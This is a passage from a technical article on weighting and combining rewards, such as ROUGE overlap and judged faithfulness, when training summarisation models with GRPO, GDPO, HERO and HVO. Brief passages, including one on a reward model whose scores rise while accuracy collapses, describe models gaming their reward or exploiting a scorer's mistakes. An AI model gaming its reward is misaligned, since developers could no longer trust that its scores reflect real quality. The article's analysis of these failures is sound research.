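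For another article, a judge that gives graded scores might rate all eight summaries as good, with a standard deviation of only 0.02. Overlap would then have twice the influence of faithfulness at the same nominal weights. *Decomposer* (2026), which trains a model to turn written music into programs, also warns that a reward with a large variance can dominate the sum despite its assigned weight.

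*SAW* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained a model to call software tools using two equally weighted rewards, one for correctness, from −3 to 3, and one for format, either 0 or 1. The correctness reward rose quickly and levelled off after 25 to 30 steps, while the format reward stayed near zero until correctness had mostly stopped rising. *SAW* attributes this to models learning different objectives at different speeds. But the correctness reward also has a range six times as wide, which could by itself make the model learn it first despite the equal weights.

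### When every summary is faithful

Now suppose that all the outputs in a group get the same faithfulness score. That score adds the same amount to every reward, so it disappears when GRPO subtracts the average. What remains is

$$A_i = \frac{w\,(\text{overlap}_i - \text{mean overlap})}{w\,\sigma_o} = \frac{\text{overlap}_i - \text{mean overlap}}{\sigma_o}$$

The weight cancels. However small w is, overlap alone sets the advantages, at full strength.

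In a group with only A, C and D, all three summaries are faithful, and their advantages are −0.54, +1.40 and −0.86 whether w is 0.99 or 0.01. Adding B to the group at w = 0.01 raises A's advantage to +0.57. A developer who sets w to 0.01 so that overlap only breaks ties would still train strongly against the paraphrase in every group without an unfaithful summary.

Groups in which every summary gets the same verdict become more common as the model gets better at faithfulness, so more of its training comes from ROUGE alone. If each summary passes the judge independently with probability p, all eight in a group get the same verdict with probability p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸. This is 17 per cent when p is 0.8, 66 per cent when it is 0.95 and 92 per cent when it is 0.99. The real figures are probably higher, because summaries of the same article tend to pass or fail together.

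One response is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a paper from NVIDIA, reports that some training methods already do this for another reason, to keep a question's difficulty from distorting its influence. The advantage is then the reward minus the average, and w keeps its meaning. At w = 0.1, the group of three gets −0.02, +0.05 and −0.03, while in the group of four B gets −0.63. Overlap still decides the direction in tied groups, but these groups move the model much less than groups in which a summary made a false claim. If nearly every group is tied, the small advantages can still produce normal-sized updates, because common optimisers such as Adam rescale each update by the recent size of the gradients.

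Dropping the division can also hurt training. Liu and colleagues trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same two tool-calling rewards. With ordinary GRPO, 76.3 per cent of its test outputs had the correct format, averaged over five runs. Without the division, none did. The researchers attribute the failure to unstable training. Another possible explanation, which they don't discuss, is that the division cancels the weights. Under ordinary GRPO, whenever all the outputs tied on correctness, the format reward set the advantages at full strength. Without the division, differences in format counted for less than differences in correctness, which could be six times as large. The cancelling gives ROUGE too much influence over faithful summaries, but it may be why this model learned the format under ordinary GRPO.

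### Putting the scores on one scale

A developer can equalise the spreads before adding the scores. The simplest way is to sample summaries from the starting model, measure each score's typical standard deviation within a group, and divide the score by that fixed value throughout training. But these values go out of date as the model changes, and they don't adjust for articles on which one score varies unusually little.

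Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO), the method that Liu and colleagues propose, recalculates the scale for every group. It turns each reward into its own advantage and adds the advantages:

$$A_i = \sum_k w_k\,\frac{r_{k,i} - \text{mean}(r_k)}{\text{std}(r_k)}$$

It then subtracts the average of these sums over the whole training batch and divides by their standard deviation, so that the advantages don't grow with the number of rewards. Without this step, training sometimes failed to converge.

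GDPO is designed to preserve distinctions that GRPO loses. Suppose two outputs are scored on two pass-or-fail rewards, and the first output fails both. GRPO gives the second output the same advantage whether it passes one check or both. Before the batch step, GDPO gives it twice as large an advantage for passing both as for passing one. The GDPO paper also discusses three outputs that each earn a total of 1, two of them from the first reward and one from the second, and states that GDPO would give them non-zero advantages. This is true only if the weights are unequal, because the two rewards' z-scores are exact opposites and cancel when weighted equally.

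On the four library headlines, equal weights give sums of −0.27 for A, −0.61 for B, +1.43 for C and −0.56 for D. If these four were the whole batch, the last step would turn them into −0.32, −0.72, +1.71 and −0.67. A scores slightly lower than with the plain sum because overlap had the smaller spread and GDPO raises its influence to match. Putting the scores on one scale makes the nominal weights accurate, but it doesn't fix ROUGE's failure to detect paraphrases.

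GDPO does help with tied groups, where one reward is the same for every output. That reward contributes zero, and the other keeps its weight. At w = 0.1, before the batch step, A gets −0.05 in the group without B and +0.43 in the group with B. The batch step divides the values in both groups by the same number, so overlap stays weak in tied groups if the batch also contains untied groups.

### Experiments with GDPO

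Liu and colleagues compared GDPO with GRPO on tool calling, mathematics and programming, but not on summaries. In the mathematics experiments, one reward checked the answer and the other checked that the response had at most 4,000 tokens. The table gives the tool-calling results, and the results on AIME, a difficult mathematics competition:

| Test and model | Measure | Before | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
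| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 31.9% | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 58.4% | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
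| AIME, Qwen3 4B | Accuracy | 63.7% | 54.6% | 56.9% |
| | Over the length limit | 71.3% | 2.5% | 0.1% |

On AIME, GRPO and GDPO both shortened answers but lost some accuracy, and GDPO lost less. Across three models and five mathematics benchmarks, GDPO produced fewer overlong responses than GRPO in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four, so the paper's claim that GDPO consistently outperforms GRPO is slightly too strong.

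For programming, one reward was the share of test cases passed, which is a soft score, and a second was for length. GDPO's programs passed more test cases than the other method's on all four benchmarks, for example 48.4 per cent against 45.1 per cent on Taco. With a third reward for code that ran without errors, the two methods' programs passed about the same share of test cases, but GDPO's had fewer errors.

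In a comparison by He and colleagues, using the same two tool-calling rewards and a newer version of the benchmark, GDPO scored higher than GRPO with the 1.5-billion-parameter model (33.8 per cent against 32.6) but lower with the 3-billion-parameter model (35.6 against 36.3).

He and colleagues also describe a weakness of GDPO that matters for judged faithfulness. Suppose one reward is the same for all four outputs in a group except for random errors of +0.05 on one output and −0.05 on another. GDPO turns those errors into z-scores of +1.41 and −1.41, nearly as large as the 1.73 that a single output gets when it stands out on the other reward. In their example, this noise reverses the order of the two best outputs. A judge's token probabilities for several faithful summaries often differ this little, whereas whole-summary verdicts would tie exactly and contribute nothing. A developer using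 GDPO with a graded judge could round the scores or set a minimum for the standard deviation.

Even with GDPO, changing a weight may not change the model's behaviour much. Liu and colleagues kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.75 and then 0.5. The share of overlong AIME responses changed by at most 1.3 points. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit. The researchers attribute this to models optimising the easier objective almost regardless of its weight. Part of the reason may be that z-scores magnify rare failures. If one response in a group of 16 is too long, its z-score for length is −3.87, so the penalty is still heavy at half weight. The weights had more predictable effects when the researchers used a simple gate that gave the length reward only to correct answers.

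### Choosing weights by hand

Most developers probably start with round-number weights. OpenAI's *Graders*, the documentation for a service that lets customers train OpenAI's models on their own rewards, shows how a developer can set them. A customer defines several graders, each of which usually returns a number from 0 to 1. A text-similarity grader can compute BLEU or several versions of ROUGE against a reference. A score-model grader sends the output to another language model with scoring instructions. A "multi" grader then combines the results with a formula the customer writes, using arithmetic and functions such as minimum, maximum and logarithm. The reward for the library headlines would take two graders and the formula "0.5 * overlap + 0.5 * faithfulness".

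The documentation's example averages an approximate match on a person's name with an exact match on an email address. An output with the wrong address scores between 0 and 0.5, and one with the right address scores between 0.5 and 1. This is the same guarantee as for faithful summaries when w is 0.5, so an exact check can take priority without a special rule.

The formula uses only one output's scores at a time, so a customer can divide by a fixed constant but can't normalise within a group as GDPO does. A score-model grader also returns 0 if the judge's answer isn't a number. With a faithfulness judge, a badly formatted reply from the judge would therefore count as a false claim. If the group's scores would otherwise be tied, that 0 could give a good summary a large penalty.

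Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the guide to a similar service on Azure, has an example closer to summarisation. It averages the BLEU score against a reference summary with an exact match against a label. The example illustrates the syntax but would make a poor reward, because both graders, as written, check the whole output. An output that matches the label exactly will usually have a very low BLEU score, and a good summary will fail the label check.

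OpenAI is shutting its service down on a timetable given in its *Deprecations* page. Since 7 May 2026, organisations that had never fine-tuned a model have been unable to start, and in July the company also excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can create new training jobs until 6 January 2027. OpenAI also offered graders for evaluating models without training them, but by mid-November 2026 it listed that part as read-only and due to shut down on 30 November. Reinforcement training may have ended earlier in practice. A customer in the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform* wrote that o4-mini was the only model available for it, and OpenAI had scheduled that model's shutdown for 23 October. The same kind of formula is still easy to write in open-source training software.

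### Searching for weights and learning them

A developer with human ratings of several summaries per article can choose the weight by computing the combined score at w = 0.1, 0.2 and so on, then keeping the weight whose scores agree best with the ratings. This takes little compute because it requires no training.

Agreement on rankings is a weak guide to GRPO, though. Suppose people rank the library headlines A, C, D, B. Any weight above 0 and below about 0.53 gets five of the six pairs right, and no weight gets all six. The search therefore scores w = 0.2 and w = 0.5 equally, although A's advantage is +0.45 at the first and −0.23 at the second. Comparing the advantages with those that the human ratings would produce would be more informative. A search also relies on summaries from one model, and the spreads change during training. Training a model at each of several weights and having people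 rate the results is more reliable, but it requires a full training run for every weight.

The weights can also be learned. Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, in *RoSRL*, trained a summariser that selects whole sentences from news articles and US legislation. Its reward is a weighted sum of five scores, and the weights change along with the summariser:

| Score | Initial weight | Learned weight |
|---|---|---|
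| Faithfulness | 0.45 | 0.269 |
| Coverage | 0.25 | 0.226 |
| Coherence | 0.20 | 0.192 |
| Length | 0.10 | 0.102 |
| Balance between sections | 0.10 | 0.212 |

The initial weights, which the researchers set by hand, add up to 1.10, although their formula requires 1. Even allowing for this, faithfulness lost about a third of its weight, and the weight on section balance more than doubled. The lower weight on faithfulness may do little harm here, since copied sentences are rarely unfaithful and a separate filter rejects summaries with unsupported names or numbers. It would be a bigger concern for a model that writes its own sentences.

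Learning the weights from the reward is risky, because the reward can rise without any change in the summaries. If D were the only headline, moving all the weight to faithfulness would raise its reward from 0.5 to 1. Preventing this requires a measure of quality outside the reward. Tran and colleagues intend the weights to favour whatever most improves the summaries, but they chose the final version by its reward on validation data, which depends on the weights. They also report that the average reward rose from about 1.0 to 1.8, but a weighted average of scores between 0 and 1 can't exceed 1. Automatic and human ratings of the summaries did improve, but the sentence-selection rules changed at the same time, so the learned weights may not have caused the improvement.

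### Weights that change during training

A fixed weight may suit one stage of training but not another. *SPARD* (2026) argues that fixed weights waste effort because different qualities stop improving at different times. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) is an earlier attempt to adjust the weights during training.

He and colleagues base their weights on each reward's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean over the current batch. A reward's weight is its share of the total:

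$$w_k = \frac{\sigma_k/\mu_k}{\sum_l \sigma_l/\mu_l}$$

The idea is that when a reward has little relative variation, most of that variation is noise. In one example, a reward the model has nearly mastered varies by 0.03 through noise, while a new reward gives 0.04 to the first of four outputs and 0 to the rest. In a plain sum, the noise cancels the first output's lead, so its advantage is 0, and another output gets +1.63 by luck. The new weights would reduce the effect of the noise. In tool-calling tests, the method improved accuracy over fixed weights by 0.1 to 1.0 points, with both GRPO and GDPO. These gains are small, but the method needs only averages and standard deviations, which are easy to compute.

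Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, use the distance to the maximum score. They start from GDPO and multiply each weight by

$$(1-s_k)^{\gamma}, \qquad s_k = \frac{\text{mean}(r_k) - \text{minimum}}{\text{maximum} - \text{minimum}}$$

where the mean is over the batch and γ sets the strength of the adjustment. If γ is 0, the result is ordinary GDPO. On mathematics problems with additional rewards for length and format, their method answered more accurately than GDPO in 12 of 15 comparisons. On another task, where the model also had to decide how long to reason, accuracy rose by 3.8 per cent on average. The main mathematics comparisons used one training run for each setting, so some of the smaller differences could be chance.

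Both methods are a poor fit for combining overlap and faithfulness. When the four headlines are treated as a whole batch, the coefficient of variation is 0.88 for overlap and 0.58 for faithfulness. This gives overlap a weight of 0.60, which is high enough for the false B to beat the true A. The second method shifts the weighting further toward overlap. Average faithfulness is 0.75 and average overlap is 0.44, so with equal starting weights and γ = 1, the multipliers are 0.25 for faithfulness and 0.56 for overlap. B's advantage becomes +0.45 and A's −0.75. Wang and colleagues derive the value of γ at which an output's advantage changes sign, which is about 0.53 for B.

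These methods treat a low average as room for improvement. Accuracy on mathematics problems can rise towards 100 per cent, but ROUGE stays low even for excellent summaries. With an average overlap of 0.40 and an average faithfulness of 0.95, the second method at γ = 1 gives overlap twelve times the weight of faithfulness, just when the remaining false claims are rare and hard to remove. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model can't always close the gap to the maximum. For ROUGE, a developer could cap the score at a level that good summaries reach. With a cap of 0.45 and the same averages, overlap would get a little over twice the weight of faithfulness.

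## Gates, products and other ways to combine scores

In a weighted sum, a high score can make up for a low one. With equal weights, the false headline B scored 0.438, all of it from words it shares with the reference. The right weights can keep false summaries below true ones, but overlap still raises a false summary's reward. A developer who wants no amount of overlap to make up for a falsehood needs a different formula.

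### Multiplying the scores

The simplest alternative is to multiply overlap by faithfulness, so that a zero on either makes the whole reward zero. The table shows the result for the library headlines, next to a gated sum, which counts overlap only if the headline is faithful:

| Candidate | Product | Advantage | Gated sum | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "officials will shut the library rather than pay for repairs" | 0.111 | −0.34 | 0.556 | +0.22 |
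| B: "council votes to open library over repair costs" | 0 | −0.69 | 0 | −1.53 |
| C: "council votes to close library" | 0.769 | +1.71 | 0.885 | +1.26 |
| D: "the vote was held on Monday" | 0 | −0.69 | 0.500 | +0.05 |

Under the product, B gets no reward for its overlap. But D, which is true but useless, ties with B, because sharing no words with the reference lowers the reward as much as making a false claim. A also gets a negative advantage, as it did with the equally weighted sum.

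The product enforces the rule only when a false summary gets exactly 0 for faithfulness. If B gets 0.5 because half its claims are supported, its reward is 0.5 × 0.875 = 0.438, nearly four times A's.

Multiplying scores has worked well on other tasks. *SAIL-RL* (2025) used three scores to train a model that reasons about images: one for deciding when to reason, one for the reasoning and one for the answer. Multiplying them gave 49.4 on the Math Vision benchmark, compared with 46.1 for averaging them. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) found that when a bonus for short answers was added to the task reward, the model quickly shortened its answers and performed much worse, whatever the weight on the bonus. Multiplying the reward by the bonus avoided this, because a short answer then gets no reward unless the model succeeds at the task.

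In those experiments, a good output can score highly on every factor. But an excellent paraphrase like A may score only 0.111 on overlap, and a product multiplies its other scores by that number, however high they are.

Some developers soften the product so that one bad factor can't reduce the reward to zero. In *SCOPE-RL*, Liu and colleagues multiply a score for useful reasoning by factors of the form 1 − λr, where r is the share of reasoning steps with a given fault and λ is below 1, so each factor stays above zero. If a false headline counted as r = 1, B would keep 1 − λ of its overlap score and would outscore A unless λ were above about 0.87.

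The *OCRia-1 Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar compromise for a model that transcribes documents. A length factor reduces the credit for content when the output is much shorter than the reference, but never to less than 30 per cent. The developers chose this over subtracting a penalty for short outputs, because subtraction could give an empty output a higher score than half a page of correct text. A floor makes sense for incomplete text, but a floor of 0.3 on faithfulness would give B 0.263, more than twice A's score.

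### Letting one score count only after another

The gated sum in the table follows a method that Liu and colleagues recommend in the GDPO paper. They set one reward to zero unless a more important one reaches a threshold t. With faithfulness as the more important reward and equal weights, the total is

$$r = 0.5 \times \text{faithfulness} + 0.5 \times g \times \text{overlap}$$

where g is 1 if faithfulness is at least t, and 0 if it is lower. With t set to 1, a true headline gets 0.5 for faithfulness plus half its overlap. B loses the 0.438 it had under the plain sum. This lowers the group's average enough to turn A's advantage from −0.23 to +0.22, although A's own reward hasn't changed. D stays well above B.

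Yu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *LazyMem*, use a similar gate for a task close to summarisation. Their model shortens old chat messages, keeping only what helps to answer a new question. A judge gives each shortened message a faithfulness grade f and a usefulness grade u, both 0, 1 or 2. The score is

$$Q = \begin{cases} (f+u)/4 & \text{if } f > 0 \\ 0 & \text{if } f = 0 \end{cases}$$

If the judge gave A full marks, C a 1 for usefulness, D a 0 for usefulness and B a 0 for faithfulness, then A would score 1, C 0.75, D 0.5 and B 0. This matches the ranking most people would choose, largely because usefulness has replaced overlap. The middle faithfulness grade is a weak point, because B would tie with D if it got a 1 for faithfulness for being partly right and a 1 for usefulness. The paper's ablations, which remove or change one part at a time, cover the amount of context and the training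 stages but not the gate, so they don't show how much the gate helped.

Gates also work with checklists. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out that in a weighted checklist, a response can make up for missing a critical criterion by satisfying easier ones, and suggests grouping criteria that must all hold. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides criteria into essential and additional ones, and sets the whole reward to zero if any essential criterion fails or if two or more essential criteria are only partly satisfied. Suppose the essential criteria for the library headlines are that the headline says the library will close and that the article supports everything in the headline. The checklist scores of 1, 0.5, 0.75 and 0.5 then become 1, 0, 0.75 and 0, and the advantages are +1.26 for A, +0.70 for C and −0.98 for B and D.

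The gate also prevents partial credit from rewarding a bad headline, as it did when B got an advantage of +1.73 because the other three headlines in its group were even worse. With the gate, all four get 0, so the model learns nothing from that group instead of learning to write headlines like B.

The method raised average scores on 15 image-and-text benchmarks by 0.8 to 1.7 points over ordinary verifiable rewards, depending on the training data. But it also changed what the reward checked and how, so the gains may not come from the gate alone.

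Strict gates waste some data when every summary in a group fails. If one summary in ten is faithful, and summaries pass or fail independently, all eight in a group fail 43 per cent of the time. Adding gates also adds chances for error. *CARE* (2026) multiplies a checklist score by several pass-or-fail checks against reward hacking, and failing any one of them makes the reward zero. If five such checks each wrongly failed 5 per cent of good summaries, and their errors were independent, 23 per cent of good summaries would get no reward.

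Gates can save computation, because an output that fails a quick check doesn't need a judge. LazyMem's training starts with only a format check and a rule-based reward for keeping the right messages. It adds the judge once enough outputs have the correct format.

### HERO: rescaling within each verdict

Tao and colleagues, at Meta, wanted the verdict to decide the main ranking without giving every failed output the same reward. Their method, HERO (Hybrid Ensemble Reward Optimization), appeared in October 2025, and they presented it at the ICLR conference in 2026. It divides a group into outputs that a verifier accepts and outputs that it rejects, then rescales a continuous score separately within each part. If q is an output's continuous score, its position within its own part is

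$$s = \frac{q - \min q}{\max q - \min q + \epsilon}$$

where the minimum and maximum cover only outputs with the same verdict, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The reward is

$$\hat r = \begin{cases} -\alpha + 2\alpha s & \text{if the verifier rejects the output} \\ 1 - \beta + 2\beta s & \text{if the verifier accepts it} \end{cases}$$

Rejected outputs score between −α and α, and accepted ones between 1 − β and 1 + β. These ranges don't overlap only if α + β is below 1. The paper allows each to be as high as 1, so the formula alone doesn't guarantee this. With both at 0.6, the best rejected output could get 0.6 and the worst accepted one 0.4. The researchers used 0.05 or 0.1 for both.

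For the library headlines, a faithfulness judge can serve as the verifier and ROUGE-L as the continuous score. With α = β = 0.1, the results are:

| Candidate | Verdict | Overlap | Position s | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | accepted | 0.111 | 0.144 | 0.929 | +0.47 |
| B | rejected | 0.875 | 0 | −0.100 | −1.71 |
| C | accepted | 0.769 | 1 | 1.100 | +0.83 |
| D | accepted | 0 | 0 | 0.900 | +0.41 |

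B is the only rejected headline, so its overlap makes no difference. All three true headlines get positive advantages, including A. But training would reinforce D almost as strongly as A, because the narrow range keeps the scores of true headlines close together. Widening the range to α = β = 0.4 would reduce D's advantage to +0.03, but A's would also fall, to +0.21.

The narrow range has no effect when all the outputs in a group get the same verdict. If every headline is judged faithful, overlap alone determines the advantages, as with the weighted sum. The product and the gated sum have the same problem.

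Groups in which every summary is false are riskier. If B appears with three false headlines that share no words with the reference, HERO gives B 0.1 and the others −0.1. B's advantage is then +1.73, as it would be for any α above zero. The product and the gates would give all four headlines 0, so the group would provide no training signal. HERO does get a signal from the group, but in this case it reinforces a false headline.

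### HERO on mathematics

In mathematics, Tao and colleagues tested giving continuous scores only to rejected solutions or only to accepted ones. Scoring rejected solutions helped more, raising accuracy from 59.4 to 61.4 per cent on easy-to-verify problems and from 62.2 to 68.4 per cent on hard-to-verify ones. A wrong solution can contain a lot of correct reasoning, and some rejected solutions are right but have their answers in an unexpected format.

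The main experiments trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 mathematics problems at a time, with groups of eight solutions. A rule-based checker gave the verdict and a 7-billion-parameter reward model gave the continuous score. The table shows average accuracy on two sets of hard-to-verify problems, as judged by GPT-4o against known answers. The model scored 47.1 per cent before reinforcement learning.

| Training problems | Reward model alone | Verifier alone | HERO |
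|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to verify | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
| Hard to verify | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

HERO did best in every row, but its lead was much smaller when the training problems were hard to verify. It also had the highest averages with a weaker model, OctoThinker-8B, but there its lead over the better single reward was larger after training on hard-to-verify problems (3.7 points) than after training on easy-to-verify ones (2.3 points).

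A larger reward model with 72 billion parameters made little difference. HERO also gives more weight to problems on which the reward model's scores vary widely, and this raised accuracy on one hard-to-verify test from 69.4 to 73.2 per cent. The paper writes this weight as a multiplier on the reward, but a multiplier shared by a whole group cancels when GRPO divides by the standard deviation. HERO presumably applies the weight to the advantages instead, since the paper calls the method "variance-aware advantage reweighting".

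The researchers also tried adding the verdict and the reward-model score, with a weight of 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 on the verdict. On the same test, the sums scored between 60.2 and 61.4 per cent, about the same as the verifier alone, which scored 61.0.

Scaling may explain part of this failure. The reward model's scores were not limited to between 0 and 1, and in one run their average rose above 40. If the scores were added without rescaling, the verdict may have had little influence even at a weight of 0.9. The comparison is good evidence against adding scores without rescaling them, but weaker evidence against adding scores that have similar spreads.

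A clearer reason not to trust the reward model alone was that its scores rose while accuracy fell. On hard-to-verify problems, its average score went from below 5 to more than 30 in the first 100 training steps, while accuracy on the MATH500 benchmark dropped from about 75 per cent at step 50 to below 20 per cent. By step 150 accuracy was close to zero.

### Why HERO may not work as well for summaries

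HERO depends on a verifier that rarely accepts wrong answers. In the researchers' test, the rule-based checkers accepted at most 1.6 per cent of wrong solutions, but faithfulness judges pass false summaries much more often. If the judge passes B by mistake, all four headlines pass, and B's high overlap gives it the top reward of 1.1. The advantages are then the same as for ROUGE-L alone, and B gets +1.13. The product and the gated sum would fail in the same way.

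Wrong rejections also cause harm. If the judge rejects A because it doesn't recognise that "officials" means the council, A falls into the lower range with B. B has the higher overlap, so it gets 0.1 and A gets −0.1. The best headline then ranks below the false one.

ROUGE is also a poor substitute for the reward model. When Tao and colleagues checked the reward model on solutions from one training step, a correct solution scored above a wrong one 92 per cent of the time in the median group. ROUGE did little or no better than chance at picking the summary people preferred. The two tests measure different things, but they suggest ROUGE would add much less information within each verdict. A coverage checklist would probably be a better continuous score.

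### Earlier attempts to balance several scores

Summarisation researchers had already tried other ways to stop one quality from improving at the expense of another. In *Multi-Dimensional Optimization for Text Summarization via Reinforcement Learning*, Ryu, Do and colleagues (2024) used UniEval, a question-answering model that scores a summary's coherence, consistency with the source, fluency and relevance. They trained small summarisers with PPO and tested two methods.

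The first uses only the lowest of the four scores as the reward. For the library headlines, the lower of overlap and faithfulness is 0.111, 0, 0.769 and 0. These values equal the products because faithfulness is always 0 or 1 for these headlines.

The second method works on the updates and leaves the rewards separate. Each score has a gradient, the direction in which changing the model's parameters would raise that score. Two gradients g₁ and g₂ conflict if their dot product is negative. The method then removes the part of g₁ that points against g₂:

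$$g_1' = g_1 - \frac{g_1 \cdot g_2}{\lVert g_2 \rVert^2}\, g_2$$

For example, if g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), their dot product is −1 and g₁′ = (0.5, 0.5). A small step in this direction still raises the first score and leaves the second unchanged. The method requires computing a gradient for each score and comparing every pair of gradients, which takes too much computation for large language models, according to *Balancing Rewards in Text Summarization* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

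On BillSum, a dataset of US legislation, both methods raised the average UniEval score of the summariser BART-large from 0.864 to 0.886. Training on a plain sum of the four rewards raised coherence, consistency and relevance, but reduced fluency from 0.864 to 0.465 and the average to 0.809. Ryu and colleagues conclude that a plain sum increases imbalance. However, the model did worse even on the sum it was supposed to maximise, which looks more like unstable training than a trade-off that a sum encourages.

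Three experts with experience of government documents rated summaries of ten bills. Their average score for agreement with the source was 3.81 for the starting model, 4.17 for the model trained with the lowest-score reward and 4.42 for the one trained with gradient projection. They didn't rate summaries from the model trained on the sum.

### HVO: multiplying margins

Song and colleagues, at the car company Li Auto, looked for a cheaper way to balance the same four scores in larger models. Their method, hypervolume optimisation (HVO), measures how far each score is above the worst one in the group and multiplies these margins. With equal weights, the reward for output i is

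$$r_i = \prod_k \min\big(\epsilon,\; r_i^k - \min_j r_j^k + \delta\big)$$

where rᵢᵏ is its score on quality k. The constant δ, which they set to 0.1, keeps the worst output on one quality from getting zero overall. The cap ε, here 0.99, limits each factor.

In the library example, D has the lowest overlap and B the lowest faithfulness. B scores about 0.098 (0.975 × 0.1) and D scores 0.099 (0.1 × 0.99), while A scores about 0.209 and C about 0.861. The constant breaks the tie between B and D by only about 0.001, and the advantages are the same as for the simple product to two decimal places.

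HVO is meant to favour balanced scores. Suppose one summary has margins of 0.4 on two qualities and another has margins of 0.7 and 0.1. Both add up to 0.8, but HVO adds δ (here 0.1) to each margin and multiplies the results, so the first summary gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and the second gets 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. The reward is the area of a rectangle with these sides, or the volume of a box with more dimensions when there are more scores, which is why the method has "hypervolume" in its name.

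The rewards also depend on the worst output in the group, so one very bad summary can make the judge's distinctions between the others nearly irrelevant. If two summaries have faithfulness scores of 0.9 and 0.8, and 0.8 is the lowest in the group, their factors are 0.2 and 0.1, and the first is twice the second. If a third summary scores 0.2, the factors become 0.8 and 0.7, and the first is only about 14% larger.

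Song and colleagues justify the method in terms of Pareto optimality. An output is Pareto optimal if no other output is at least as good on every score and better on at least one. Maximising hypervolume is meant to move the model towards the set of such outputs, called the Pareto front. Maximising a sum with positive weights also picks a Pareto-optimal output, but it can miss balanced ones. If three summaries score (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.45, 0.45), one of the first two always has the highest weighted sum, whereas the third has the highest product.

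Pareto optimality doesn't depend on which scores matter most. Among the library headlines, C has more overlap than A and D and is equally faithful, so neither A nor D is Pareto optimal. B is Pareto optimal because it has more overlap than any other headline. The Pareto front therefore consists of C and the false headline, B, and leaves out the best headline. A balance between fluency and relevance is often desirable, but a half-faithful summary isn't a good compromise.

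### HVO on news and legislation

The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on UniEval scores, using groups of eight summaries. It compared HVO with ordinary GRPO on an equally weighted sum:

| Dataset | Training | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BillSum | None | 0.958 | 0.843 | 0.820 | 0.948 | 0.892 |
| | Sum | 0.959 | 0.823 | 0.912 | 0.955 | 0.912 |
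| | HVO | 0.964 | 0.853 | 0.939 | 0.955 | 0.928 |
| CNN/DailyMail | None | 0.890 | 0.820 | 0.932 | 0.874 | 0.879 |
| | Sum | 0.908 | 0.903 | 0.922 | 0.954 | 0.922 |
| | HVO | 0.961 | 0.926 | 0.951 | 0.934 | 0.943 |

On BillSum, the plain sum lowered consistency from 0.843 to 0.823 while the average rose from 0.892 to 0.912. A developer who looked only at the average would miss that the summaries had become less faithful, at least according to UniEval. HVO improved all four scores on both datasets, but its gain in consistency on BillSum was only 0.01, and the plain sum produced more relevant news summaries.

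When UniEval scores were the only reward, the summaries became extremely short during training. To prevent this, the researchers added a length reward:

$$R_{\text{length}} = \frac{1}{1 + (x/16)^2}$$

where x is the difference between the summary's compression ratio (the length of the source divided by the length of the summary) and the average ratio for human summaries. If the average ratio is 15, a summary with a ratio of 31 gets 0.5 and one with a ratio of 47 gets 0.2. But a copy of the whole source has a ratio of 1 and still gets 0.57. The formula is therefore much better at preventing very short summaries than very long ones, which is what this training needed. It's unclear whether the model trained on the plain sum also had the length reward, so some of HVO's lead could come from that.

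The biggest limitation is that UniEval provided both the training rewards and the test scores. A model can learn to exploit a scorer's mistakes, and testing it with the same scorer can't reveal this. The paper's other measure, a hypervolume score, uses the same UniEval scores and the formula that HVO maximises. HVO averaged 0.943 on news and GPT-4 averaged 0.921, but HVO had an advantage because it was trained on the scores used in the test. The results show that HVO raises UniEval scores more evenly than a plain sum does. Song and colleagues report no human ratings, so the results don't show whether people would prefer HVO's summaries.

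## Results of training summarisers on combined rewards

Unlike the HVO experiments, several studies from 2025 and 2026 evaluated the finished summaries at least partly with something other than the training rewards. One of these studies trained models to summarise conversations, using the rewards closest to the library example's mix of overlap and judged faithfulness.

### Conversations: overlap plus four principles

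Mei, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Overlap Metrics*, first trained Qwen models on reference summaries and then used GRPO with the reward

$$R = \text{BERTScore} + 0.5\,\text{ROUGE} + 0.3\,\text{length} + \text{principles}$$

ROUGE here is the average of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. The length term is highest when a summary is about as long as the reference. For the last term, a judge grades the summary from 1 to 5 on four principles: coverage of key information (40 per cent of the grade), correct reading of implied motives and attitudes (30 per cent), faithfulness (20 per cent) and conciseness (10 per cent).

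Faithfulness makes up only a fifth of one of the four terms. If every term runs from 0 to 1, the false headline B can lose at most 0.2 under the faithfulness principle. B's average ROUGE is 0.82 and A's is 0.07, so B leads by 0.37 after weighting. A good judge would also mark B down for coverage, because B gets the decision wrong, so A might still win. The judge would have more influence if its grades were added without rescaling.

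The coverage principle requires a summary to include a request or proposal, a refusal and an insistence, which suits only some conversations. In one of the paper's examples, Amanda offers Jerry cookies and he accepts, so there is no refusal to report.

The first dataset, CSDS, has 9,101 Chinese customer-service conversations for training. The researchers left out the principles here because their faithfulness checker doesn't work in Chinese. They added the other rewards one at a time, with models of 3 and 7 billion parameters:

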